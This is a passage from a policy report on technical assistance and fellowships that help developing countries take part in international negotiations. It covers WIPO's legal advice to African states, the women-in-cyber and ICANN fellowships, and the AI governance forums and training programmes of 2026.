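WIPO says it only responds to requests. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) quotes a WIPO official who described WIPO's advice on legislation as confidential, neutral and non-binding. WIPO's slides *Copyright Technical Assistance and Capacity Building* state that the goal is advice based on informed choices by member states. WIPO agrees on the aims with the government before drafting its advice.

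This defence is fair when a government knows its options, but weaker when the officials requesting assistance learned the subject from the organisation that provides it. According to the slides, assistance is often tied to plans that include joining treaties. WIPO has an interest in more countries joining the treaties it runs.

Some African officials did want stronger protection. A senior patent official in Burkina Faso argued that anyone who developed millet or maize suited to the Sahel deserved a reward. One in Benin thought Western companies would not share technology without stronger protection. Deere suspects that many such statements came more from a wish to look like committed members of the system than from analysis, but the arguments are reasonable and the officials may have believed them.

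OAPI's head said that involving members more fully would have slowed the reform and that solidarity mattered more than special treatment for the poorest members. Four members had to comply with TRIPS by 2000, and because all members share one law, the rest were tied to that deadline too. But in 2002 OAPI's ministers postponed the sections on plants and computer chips because nobody in the region had the expertise to run them, so delay was possible, and they could also have considered a later start for the least developed members.

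Trade pressure mattered too. Around 2000, the United States and the EU were negotiating agreements with African countries that linked trade preferences to intellectual property. No OAPI member had lost its preferences over intellectual property by the time Deere wrote, but officials had reason to fear it. They had settled the text in December 1998, which suggests that this pressure affected ratification more than content. The French government had lobbied for the plant convention earlier. A 2012 review of the book on the blog Afro-IP also stresses that Deere blames a combination of causes, from national politics to international trade.

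### The 2011 review of WIPO's assistance

Developing countries had complained for years about WIPO's advice, and in 2007 its members adopted a "Development Agenda" of 45 recommendations. One led to an independent review of WIPO's assistance from 2008 to 2010. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Debate At WIPO Over Process For Technical Assistance Review* (2011), the reviewers were Santiago Roca, a Peruvian economics professor, and Carolyn Deere Birkbeck. Deere Birkbeck had studied OAPI and founded Intellectual Property Watch, so much of the critical evidence on this subject is not fully independent.

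Shashikant's *WIPO* (2011) summarised the findings for Third World Network, which campaigns on these issues. The reviewers interviewed staff, surveyed governments and visited six countries, but confidentiality limited how much of the legal advice they could examine. They found that WIPO did not volunteer advice on flexibilities. Some governments thought it would be inappropriate to ask for this advice, or expected WIPO to refuse.

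Deere Birkbeck and Roca saw one draft law that WIPO had written for a least developed country. It covered more than nine kinds of intellectual property, from patents to traditional handicrafts. A parliament with little expertise would struggle to consider so many subjects at once and could easily give up extra time it was entitled to on some of them. The reviewers recommended that outside lawyers check WIPO's draft laws, that independent academics review its training materials, and that an evaluation body report directly to member states.

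WIPO's members set up a working group to consider the review. Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, which employed Deere Birkbeck, wrote in *GEG Proposals Discussed At The World Intellectual Property Organization* that members were taking up some key recommendations. In 2016 the members approved a six-point proposal that, among other things, asked WIPO to compile its existing methods of giving assistance. WIPO (2018) did so, seven years after the review.

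Outside scrutiny of the legal advice was harder to get. Developing countries proposed a review of it in 2017, but the proposal failed. *WIPO's Development Agenda and Development-oriented Capacity-building* (Deere Birkbeck, 2015) lists improvements that WIPO's secretariat said it had made, but also describes continuing disagreement about what the assistance was for.

*Examen extérieur indépendant sur l'assistance technique fournie par l'OMPI*, a second external review, by Andrade Costa, Santa Cruz and Ogada, covered 2017 to 2022. The reviewers came from Brazil, Chile and Kenya. WIPO's *Report on the Committee on Development and Intellectual Property* (2025) shows that members were still discussing the review's recommendations in May 2025. Third World Network reported that at WIPO's assemblies in July 2026, developing countries were still asking for transparent work that preserved their freedom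 to set policy.

### What to ask about an adviser

A government can protect itself by asking who chose the adviser. OAPI's secretariat chose the drafter of the Bangui revision. The outside contributors had their own interests, since UPOV gained members and the French patent office represented a country whose companies held patents in the region. A ministry without experts has difficulty judging free advice from the leading authority. It can get a second opinion from an adviser with different funders, or use an organisation it partly owns, such as the Advisory Centre on WTO Law. The same precautions apply when companies or powerful governments pay for training on AI.

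A government should also ask who sees the advice. The Quaker lunches in Geneva were also confidential, which protected delegates from the other side in a negotiation, whereas secrecy about a draft law mainly keeps it from the people who will live under it. WIPO's slides describe the advice as confidential "on WIPO side", which suggests that governments are free to publish it.

Finally, the ministries that will bear the costs need to take part in the negotiations before the text is fixed: the health ministry for drug patents and the agriculture ministry for seeds. Their participation does not guarantee a different result. A representative of Burkina Faso's agriculture ministry, for example, defended the plant convention as "the path of reason". But a ministry that has compared the options can at least explain why it accepted the stricter one.

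Evaluators need to ask about those options too. The revised agreement would count as a success at rung five of the ladder of results, because 16 countries applied an international rule at home. But an evaluator who counted new laws would have missed the main problem, that some officials did not know how much they were free to refuse.

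## Fellowships in cyber security talks and internet governance

Since 2020, a fellowship has brought women diplomats to UN talks on how governments should behave online, and women now make more than half the speeches there. However, counting speeches can mislead an evaluator as much as counting laws. An older fellowship brings newcomers to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Only governments make decisions in the UN talks, whereas anyone can join ICANN's policy work, so the two fellowships show different ways for a newcomer to gain influence.

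### The UN talks and what a fellow gets

UN members have discussed cyber security since 1998. Small expert groups did much of the early work, and in 2019 the UN set up a working group open to all members. Its successor held 11 week-long sessions between December 2021 and July 2025 and took decisions by consensus. It dealt with online threats, international law and 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage critical infrastructure. A separate committee negotiated a convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

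When the first working group met in September 2019, women made up 32% of the 414 participants and led 24% of the delegations, according to *Gender in Cyber Diplomacy* (2019) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In February 2020, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom launched the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship. *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship* (2020), an announcement by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a fellowship for 35 early to mid-career diplomats from South-East Asia, the Pacific, South America and the Commonwealth. The United States and Germany later became sponsors too.

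The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which coordinates cyber capacity-building, arranges each fellow's trip to New York, where she joins her country's delegation. Sponsors pay for the trip. Before the December 2024 session, 47 fellows practised drafting speeches and national positions in a one-day online course. In 2025, 40 fellows from 34 states had four days of training in New York, ending four days before the final session began. They studied the norms and international law, practised public speaking and negotiating, and met the chair of the talks, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. UNIDIR, which also runs a Women in AI Fellowship, helped to organise the training (UNIDIR, 2025).

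The original plan also matched fellows with senior colleagues in New York. GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship* describes mentoring only as a proposal, so the mentoring may have lapsed. More than 110 women from 55 states have taken part, according to ONE Conference's *Cyber Diplomacy Through the WiC Fellowship*, or over 120, according to GFCE.

### How much the fellowship raised women's share of speeches

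In the February 2020 session, the first with fellows, women made 42% of the speeches. Fellows made 15% of the women's speeches, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship*, or about 6% of all speeches. If men had made those speeches instead, women's share would have been about 36%, so the fellows' own speeches raised it by at most six percentage points.

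The pandemic made it possible to check this estimate. Cyber Policy Portal records that the programme moved online, and GFCE's list of the working group sessions the programme supported starts only in March 2022. At the previous session, in December 2021, women's share was 37%, close to what the 2020 figures imply without fellows. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, found that the share was 43–48% in the next four sessions, rose to 55% in December 2023 and stayed above 50% until the talks ended.

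The timing fits, but the pandemic also affected which other delegates could travel, and the 2020 figure comes from a different count. Women's participation was also already growing. The first UN expert group on cyber security, in 2004–2005, had two women among its 20 members, and the group that began in 2019 had ten among 25. In 2018, the UN Secretary-General had promised to seek equal numbers of women and men on such panels.

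General progress probably does not explain the whole increase. Women's average share in disarmament diplomacy is still only 34%, according to UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025), although that figure may not be based on speeches. The fellowship was also large enough to affect women's share. States made 3,210 statements over the 11 sessions, or about 290 per session, according to Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026). The rise in women's share from 37% in the first session to 53% in the last is equivalent to about 47 speeches per session. If each of the 40 fellows in July 2025 had made one speech that a man would otherwise have made, they would account for most of the rise.

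Nobody can tell whether they did, because neither UNIDIR nor GFCE reports how often fellows spoke after 2020. Dominioni and Persi Paoli say initiatives such as the fellowship played a "direct role" in the improvement, but their institute helped train the fellows.

The fellowship may also have helped more countries speak. Between 71 and 92 of the UN's 193 members spoke in each session, not counting those that only joined a group's statement. The number of African speakers rose noticeably and in some sessions doubled, while slightly fewer Latin American and Caribbean countries spoke in the later sessions. Cybil Portal's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship* lists 41 countries that had fellows, 13 of them African and five Latin American or Caribbean, which fits this pattern. But 18 were in the Asia-Pacific group, where the number of speakers changed little. Many of these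 18 had already had fellows in 2020, so any increase in speakers may have come before the count began.

Researchers could answer much of this from the fellows' names, the speakers' lists and the recordings. They could compare how often a country spoke in sessions with and without a fellow, and check whether it kept speaking after its fellow stopped coming. The second check would help show whether a fellowship had reached the top rung of the ladder of results.

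### What happened to the texts

Speaking is only the second rung of the ladder, and fewer countries spoke when negotiating a text than when discussing the issues. The final report of July 2025 gave developing countries some of what they wanted by establishing a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, with a special group on capacity-building. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* calls the group "a meaningful step". Countries raised capacity-building under every agenda item, so demand for it was far broader than the fellowship.

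The same session also showed that even a large number of speakers can achieve little when decisions need consensus. States had argued for years about whether to write new norms or apply the existing ones, and left much of that argument to the new forum. The Arab Group joined the consensus but thought the capacity-building provisions were insufficient. In Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*, published before the final session, Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft said that consensus let a few states block progress and that the talks had produced few tangible results.

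Digital Watch reported that Tonga and Vanuatu, which both had fellows, praised the process as transformative for small islands, and that many delegations thanked the fellowship. The text that most clearly reflects the fellowship is the first draft of the final report, which recognised that more women were taking part. The United States, which had sponsored the fellowship in earlier years but was not on UNIDIR's list of sponsors for the July 2025 training, dissociated itself from paragraphs in the final report that referred to gender. Even if the fellowship did inspire the draft's wording on women, that wording would not have changed what states may do online.

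The evidence from the cybercrime convention is similar. GFCE's *Women in Cyber Fellows Achieve Milestone at AHC* says that fellows such as Donna Owiti of Kenya could "significantly influence the negotiations", but it does not name a clause that any of them proposed or changed. Owiti's comment in the article is about what she learned. By contrast, DFAT's *Multilateral Engagement* names the parts of the convention that Australia says it influenced, including the offences of grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. Neither claim is independent, but a researcher could check Australia's against the drafts.

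The fellowship's sponsors were also parties to the talks. Australia's ministry says it shapes debate on cyber issues in line with the country's values and interests, and a fellow who trains at a sponsor's mission will probably hear the sponsor's view first. Critics saw the same conflict of interest in donor-paid trade advisers, although a week of training gives a sponsor much less influence than an adviser inside a ministry does. UNIDIR designed part of the 2025 course, which was a sensible precaution.

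GFCE also lists national capacity to take part in UN cyber talks among the fellowship's long-term goals. The share of speeches and the number of fellows do not measure this. As with the WTO's placements, the organisers would need to publish how many former fellows still work on the subject for their governments. Attendance at the Global Mechanism will be a useful check, but Australia is still paying for women from South-East Asia and the Pacific to go, so researchers would have to count supported and unsupported attendees separately.

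Gafoor also offered a cheaper form of help by sending every delegation guiding questions before each session on the topics to be discussed. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that these helped delegates prepare and sometimes helped the talks get past a deadlock. A small ministry that knows the questions in advance can write instructions on the two or three that matter most to it.

### ICANN's fellowship and its first ten years

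ICANN makes policy on matters such as who may run a new domain ending and what rules sellers of domain names must follow. Volunteers do much of the work, in groups that represent different interests, including governments, domain name companies, non-commercial users and ordinary internet users. They hold conference calls, argue on mailing lists and draft reports for public comment. ICANN also holds three large public meetings a year.

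ICANN's fellowship began in 2007 with 15 places at a meeting and had grown to 60 a decade later. According to ICANN's *Community Consultation Process to Review Current Fellowship Program* (2018), each fellow received an economy-class flight, a hotel room, a stipend and coaching. In return, fellows had to write a report within a month and were expected to contribute to ICANN's work afterwards. One person could receive up to three fellowships.

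ICANN surveyed its former fellows in 2017, and few of the programmes for diplomats have done this as thoroughly. It reached 597 of the 602 former fellows, and 317 replied. The table gives the figures from ICANN (2017), recalculated as shares of all 602.

| How former fellows described themselves | Number | Share of all former fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, or still learning | 94 | 16% |
| Member or observer of a group | 98 | 16% |
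| Active contributor | 67 | 11% |
| Current or former leader | 24 | 4% |
| "Ambassador", who also teaches newcomers | 34 | 6% |
| Did not answer | 285 | 47% |

The top three categories, from active contributor upwards, contain 125 people. They are 39% of those who answered but only 21% of all former fellows. The true share is probably closer to 21%, because people who had lost interest in ICANN were less likely to answer its survey. The categories are also imprecise, since 223 people described themselves as at least a member or observer of a group but only 198 said they were currently involved.

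Fewer still worked on policy. Of the 198 who were involved, 61 were active in or led working groups, and 35 did the same for public comments. Almost half belonged to At-Large, the part of ICANN that represents ordinary internet users. Its advisory committee reported that the vast majority of the former fellows who became active there did outreach and administration rather than policy work.

Of the 118 who were no longer involved, 61% blamed a lack of money to attend meetings or other activities, 31% did not know how to join a group, and 28% said their employer would not give them time. Much of ICANN's policy work takes place online, so the answers about money suggest that many fellows saw meetings as the main way to take part.

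### Criticism of the travel funding and what ICANN changed

In early 2018 ICANN proposed cutting the number of fellows from 60 to 30 per meeting to save money. Each fellow cost $3,348 on average, so the cut would have saved about $300,000 a year from a budget of $138 million. In *Should ICANN cut free travel, or its own staff?*, Murphy (2018) calculated that only a third of all the fellows ICANN had funded said they were still taking part. Two former fellows were on ICANN's board and about ten were on its staff, but Murphy did not know whether they would have become so involved without the fellowship.

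Critics inside ICANN made similar points. The At-Large committee said the programme should clearly be "not tourism, but a path towards active engagement" (ALAC, 2018). It complained that fellows used the public forum to ask why ICANN did not regulate dangerous content, which is not ICANN's job. It also wanted fellows compared with people who had joined ICANN without a fellowship.

In ICANN's *Draft Summary of Findings from the Community Consultation* (2018), respondents thought the fellowship programme was good at bringing in people from underserved regions but weaker at getting them involved in policy. About half could not say how well it was meeting its goal, because nobody had measured it. Some saw it only as a source of travel money, and one said that the fellows were relatively privileged and friends of earlier fellows. Bopanna (2018), in *DIDP #32 On ICANN's Fellowship Program*, asked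 ICANN whether anyone had received more than three fellowships.

ICANN then changed the selection criteria, improved the preparation, and let its policy and advisory groups appoint the mentors and the selection committee. Mentors could now be people who did policy work themselves, while previously all the coaches were former fellows. Proposals for measuring success included counting the fellows who drafted policy reports and requiring those who wanted to return to join 75% of their working group's calls.

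ICANN (2022) presents the results of an October 2021 survey of 86 recent fellows as a success for the new design. Of those who answered, 84% were still involved. Even if everyone who did not answer had left, at least 60% of the 86 were still involved, compared with a third of the 602 in the 2017 survey. But the groups are not comparable, because the 2017 survey included people who had been fellows up to ten years before, while some of the recent fellows had started less than a year earlier. Eight of the recent fellows had drafted or co-led policy reports. This is a better measure than involvement because it corresponds to the third rung of the ladder, tabling text, and other participants can verify it.

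The best long-term figure comes from ICANN (2022), which reported that 119 of its 813 fellows, or 15%, held positions in its community or on its board, and that another 13 worked for it. Positions are easier to verify than survey answers, although the count includes both board seats and much smaller roles. None of the programmes for treaty negotiators described so far has published a comparable figure for all its alumni.

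ICANN now also has the comparison group that its critics wanted. For its June 2026 meeting in Seville, it chose 40 former fellows from 78 eligible applications, according to CADE's *ICANN announces fellowship recipients for ICANN86 Policy Forum*. Researchers could follow successful and unsuccessful applicants for three years and compare how many reports each group drafted. The selectors presumably picked the most promising people, so the fairest comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got a place and those who narrowly missed one.

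### A country's influence and a person's influence

A UN fellow speaks for her government, so her influence depends on what it has decided. Without instructions, she can still speak about the need for training, but she cannot safely accept or reject a new norm. Her training in drafting national positions can help with this only if officials at home use the drafts. If her ministry moves her to another post, her successor may know none of the people she met.

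An ICANN fellow can join a working group without asking a ministry for permission. People who answer messages and draft text for several years build a reputation that they keep when they change jobs. This is probably a large part of why so many former fellows hold positions. The Global Mechanism may allow something similar because it is permanent, but only if governments keep sending the same delegates.

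Volunteers in an open forum must find the time and money to take part themselves. The At-Large committee describes calls "at all hours of the day and night" and notes that its members, unlike people who work in the domain industry, generally have no employer to pay for their travel. A company in the industry can pay someone to follow every call. People can therefore join an open forum without a government's permission, but those with a financial interest in the result still have an advantage.

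A fellow's success in an open forum may also do little for the fellow's government. Only 7% of the involved former fellows in the 2017 survey, about 14 people, were active in ICANN's committee of governments. One Brazilian official wrote that government employees could take part only through this committee, and that budget limits prevented it. The ICANN fellowship has given people from underrepresented countries lasting positions, but a government that wants its own influence there has to give an official the time and travel money to take part for years.

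## Who takes part in AI governance in 2026 and what training exists

A government has to divide its officials' time and travel money among several AI governance forums, only some of which it has a right to join. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly from the global South, took part in none of the seven major AI governance initiatives it examined (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

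The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. In July 2026, 163 countries sent delegations to the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. If all were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 attended. But the Dialogue takes no decisions, so this is progress in attending and speaking, the first two rungs of the ladder of results. Poor countries are still scarce in some forums where specialists work out how to test AI systems.

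| Forum | How a country takes part | What it produces | The poorest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly appoints individual experts | Assessments of the evidence | At least 4 of 40 members are from LDCs |
| Global Dialogue | By right | A summary by the co-chairs | 163 countries in 2026, with no breakdown by income |
| AI summits | The host invites it | Voluntary declarations | One low-income signatory in 2023 |
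| Network of AI safety institutes | Existing members admit it | Shared testing methods | None when it began in 2024 |
| Technical standards bodies | Through its standards body or as a UN member | Voluntary standards | Can join, but need specialists |

### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise, while balancing regions and genders. The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (Danish, 2026, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*).

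Nearly half the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI come from developing regions, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from four least developed countries (LDCs): Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda. That gives the LDCs about a tenth of the seats, although they make up more than a fifth of the UN's members.

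As at ICANN, a seat gives influence to a person more than to a government. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so the Ugandan member does not speak for Uganda. The co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations. They thought this would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

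The members can still influence which problems governments hear about. Their first report, in July 2026, attributed the gap between countries to their capacity to influence AI's development as well as their access to AI. Danish wants the members to map where governments discuss AI safety, who takes part, and whether developing countries' priorities are considered fairly, which would update the advisory body's count.

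### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists over 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, gives figures of 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. The organisers ran at most two thematic discussions at once, which suits small delegations much better than the crowded timetable of the climate talks. There were also 59 side events.

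Governments, organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions before the meeting. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A funder that offers to train officials in AI safety may therefore find that their ministries would prefer computing power or better internet connections. But some organisations want both. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for infrastructure funding and for poorer countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation methods.

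Delegations also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on international human rights law. Neither Japan's statement nor that of the G77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. Uruguay, which had spoken for the G77 at the General Assembly in February, therefore went further than the group. EJIL: Talk! argues that access to technology is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

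The Dialogue ended without a negotiated text. On 8 September its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw growing agreement in four areas:

- AI is promising if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
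- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The first two points match what developing countries had asked for, but the summary contains only the co-chairs' own observations, so no delegation can claim that it got a clause included. The two ambassadors had the most direct say over the wording, which fits the International Peace Institute's advice that small states can gain influence by chairing talks. One of the next co-chairs comes from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people that also has a member on the scientific panel, and the other comes from South Korea.

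Santosh Sidgel, who runs a digital rights organisation in Nepal and attended on a funded place, found the meeting useful but writes in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026) that the situation of developing countries received relatively little attention. Sidgel wants those countries to agree on common positions before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Preparation will matter more for the second Global Dialogue on AI in New York than it did for the first in Geneva. The new co-chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings will feed into the September 2027 review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, so delegates will need instructions on what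 their governments can accept. But the General Assembly has so far agreed to only one more Dialogue, so training that covers only this process could soon lose much of its value.

Governments also disagree about how much the UN should do. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. The United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

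The scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A rule that those two governments do not accept will have little effect on the most capable systems, which limits what a country can gain from influence at the UN.

### Summits, safety institutes and standards bodies

AI summits have been more exclusive because the host decides whom to invite. The United Kingdom invited 30 nations to the first one in 2023. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each nation then nominated an adviser for the report, so an invitation also brought a role in assessing the evidence. Rwanda was the only low-income country to sign that summit's declaration.

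South Korea, France and India hosted the later summits. India's, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the global South, according to UNOSSC's *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The New Delhi declaration covered seven themes, including secure and trusted AI. Most of the others concerned access, skills and the use of AI for growth or social good. The declaration also promoted voluntary schemes to help countries copy successful AI applications. The summits had been moving away from safety before New Delhi, so wider participation does not explain the whole change.

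Government institutes that test AI systems formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, of which only Kenya was not high-income. Members compare testing methods, so a country needs people who can test AI systems before it can contribute much. The network does not make rules.

Testers also need access to the systems. The US institute has agreements with five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small government would struggle to get the same terms. Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met in July 2026 to discuss the summer's summits generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators in addition to these institutes. That could give specialists from countries without an institute another way to take part.

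Shaping technical standards also takes specialists. National standards bodies vote on drafts in a joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that any UN member can join, has worked on benchmarks for AI. At a meeting of diplomats, UN officials and experts in February 2026, participants called technical standards a "hidden power" in AI governance, according to the United Nations Foundation. Under WTO rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so countries that don't take part in setting them run the same risk as they do with food standards.

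The number of forums is a problem for governments with few staff. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The United States leads a group of 24 signatories on supply chains for chips and AI, and El Salvador joined it shortly before co-chairing the Dialogue. The leaders of Rwanda and Togo sit with technology executives on a new ITU commission. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* warns that African states will keep negotiating alone with powerful blocs unless they treat the African Union's AI strategy as a common starting point.

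### Fellowships and travel grants

Existing support for people from underrepresented countries consists mainly of short courses and help with attending meetings.

| Programme | Length and size | Content | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR Women in AI Fellowship | Five days, 33 diplomats in 2026 | Governance of AI, especially military AI | Twelve governments and Microsoft |
| Global Majority AI Fellowship | Up to three nights in Geneva | Attendance, visibility and a network | Heinrich Böll Foundation |
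| UN participation support | Two-day Dialogue | Attendance | Three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry |
| MAP-AI | Since 2025 | Attendance, submissions and meetings | Global Network Initiative and a university centre in Delhi run it |

UNIDIR's course comes closest to training in AI safety. Women diplomats from 32 countries and one regional organisation attended in June 2026, according to UNIDIR (2026). They studied how AI works, how it can be biased and how the laws of war apply to it. They also practised negotiating rules for military AI and met specialists, military personnel and company representatives. More than 200 people from 100 countries had applied.

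The course should help a diplomat follow a debate about autonomous weapons. It probably can't prepare her to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly, which takes technical skills that a week of lectures and exercises can't teach. UNIDIR reports "overwhelmingly positive feedback", but in other fields satisfaction scores have not been a good guide to results.

Microsoft helped pay for the course and also sells AI, so it has an interest in how officials think about regulation. Its influence was probably small, because it was one of 13 donors and UNIDIR ran the programme. The risk of one-sided teaching, like that given to patent officials in francophone Africa, would be greater if a single company paid for the course and chose the teachers.

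The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* is for civil society experts who live in countries that receive development aid. It offers flights, accommodation and help with registration for the Geneva meeting. In return, fellows write a short statement about the issues they want to raise and post about the event on social media. The call for applications encourages them to stay involved until the New York meeting, but the promised funding covers only Geneva. The call lists human rights, bias, ecology, labour and conflict as the main issues. It mentions no course, so the programme is closer to a travel grant than to the fellowships for climate negotiators.

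Applicants for the Böll fellowship also had to apply for the UN's own support, so the two programmes overlap. The UN's other donors supported selected individuals from developing countries. These donors were the German Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Slovak foreign ministry and the ASEAN Foundation, which serves South-East Asia. The Dialogue has no equivalent of the trust fund that pays for delegates to the climate talks.

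MAP-AI, which paid for Sidgel's trip, is the closest of the four to a university scheme. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi launched it in 2025 to widen participation in AI governance. Its members sent submissions to the Dialogue and met the day's other participants afterwards, according to the Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Sidgel has a Nepali organisation to return to, so what he learned may stay in Nepal, though mostly outside government.

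Governments take part in the Dialogue through their UN missions. Of the four programmes, only UNIDIR's is specifically for government officials, and it trains diplomats. None is designed for the ministry officials at home who have to write the diplomats' instructions.

### Plans and proposed funds

In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a network for countries to exchange help on AI capacity-building and pressed governments to create a Global Fund for AI, which is still a proposal. A year earlier he had published a report on voluntary ways to fund such work, according to IISD (2025). The UN also has an online hub that lists more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments, companies and others. The total includes promises, and the entries cover much more than training.

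China presents itself as a partner for countries that lack AI capacity. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, told the Dialogue that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI technology, audit its safety and set standards. Song said China was helping through the UN, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

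The Chinese plans published in July 2026 focus more on using AI. One document collects successful applications from more than 20 countries, and the other is an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. The United States also puts adoption first. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. A government that wants to learn how to audit AI systems may therefore find it easier to get help adopting them.

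None of these programmes appears to have published an evaluation. Most are too new to show lasting effects, but UNIDIR could count how many of its earlier fellows still work on AI for their governments. Experienced negotiators are already leaving for other jobs. For example, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is now a fellow at an American think tank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

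Those who stay will need regular updates. The scientific panel reported that AI agents' capacity to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it will grow about threefold to sevenfold between UNIDIR's course in June 2026 and the New York meeting in May 2027.

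## Which designs produced lasting influence

The AI programmes are too new to show what lasts, so this comparison relies on older ones. No evaluator has shown that any of the older programmes gave a country influence it could exercise again after the support ended. The lasting results were usually rules or institutions, while trained people were much easier to lose.

The table compares the main cases. It includes the Joint Integrated Technical Assistance Programme (JITAP), through which the WTO and two other international agencies helped eight African countries with trade policy. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Aid for Trade?* (2005) examines JITAP's work in two of those countries. Each case's rung is the highest on the ladder of results that evaluators or organisers linked to the support. Evidence is strong if independent researchers traced a specific result to the support, moderate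 if records fit the claim but other explanations remain, and weak if the claim rests mainly on what participants or organisers said.

| Programme | Support and length | Cost | Highest rung | Evidence | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEF climate project | Courses, guides and small grants, 2014–2020 | $3.9 million | 4 (the 1.5°C goal) | Weak | A stronger LDC Group that still needs donors |
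| ecbi training | Repeated workshops and bursaries since 2005 | €1.94 million for 2015–2020 | 4 (joint positions affected decisions) | Weak | Alumni who mentor newcomers |
| Quaker meetings on patents | Expert advice, 1999–2004 | CHF 477,301 for 2001–2002 | 4 (the Doha Declaration) | Moderate | The declaration, but few of the contacts |
| Advisory Centre on WTO Law | Permanent legal service since 2001 | CHF 1.6 million in 2002 | 5 (laws that comply with WTO rules), plus disputes | Moderate | The Centre, which clients still need |
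| Brazil's internships | Four-month placements from 2003 | Mostly paid by law firms | Disputes only | Weak | Trade lawyers in Brazilian firms |
| JITAP | Committees, courses and studies, almost five years | About $1.5 million per country | 3 (a proposal on cotton) | Moderate | A trade committee on Burkina Faso's state budget |
| Hub and Spokes | Advisers in ministries from 2004 | About €365,000 per adviser | None documented | None | Unknown |
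| ODI Fellows | Two-year posts in ministries | About £86,000 per Fellow | 5 (new policies and systems) | Strong for the Fellows' own work | Working systems in a few ministries |
| Codex travel fund | Funded seats for 3–7 years | Unknown | 1 (higher attendance) | Moderate | Unknown |
| Codex national projects | Up to three years | Up to $150,000 per country | 5 (a food safety law) | Weak | The Maldives' law |
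| Advice on the Bangui revision | Drafting and training, 1996–1999 | Unknown | 5 (a shared patent law) | Strong | Stricter rules than TRIPS required |
| Women in cyber fellowship | Travel and short courses since 2020 | Unknown | 2 (more speeches by women) | Moderate | Unknown |
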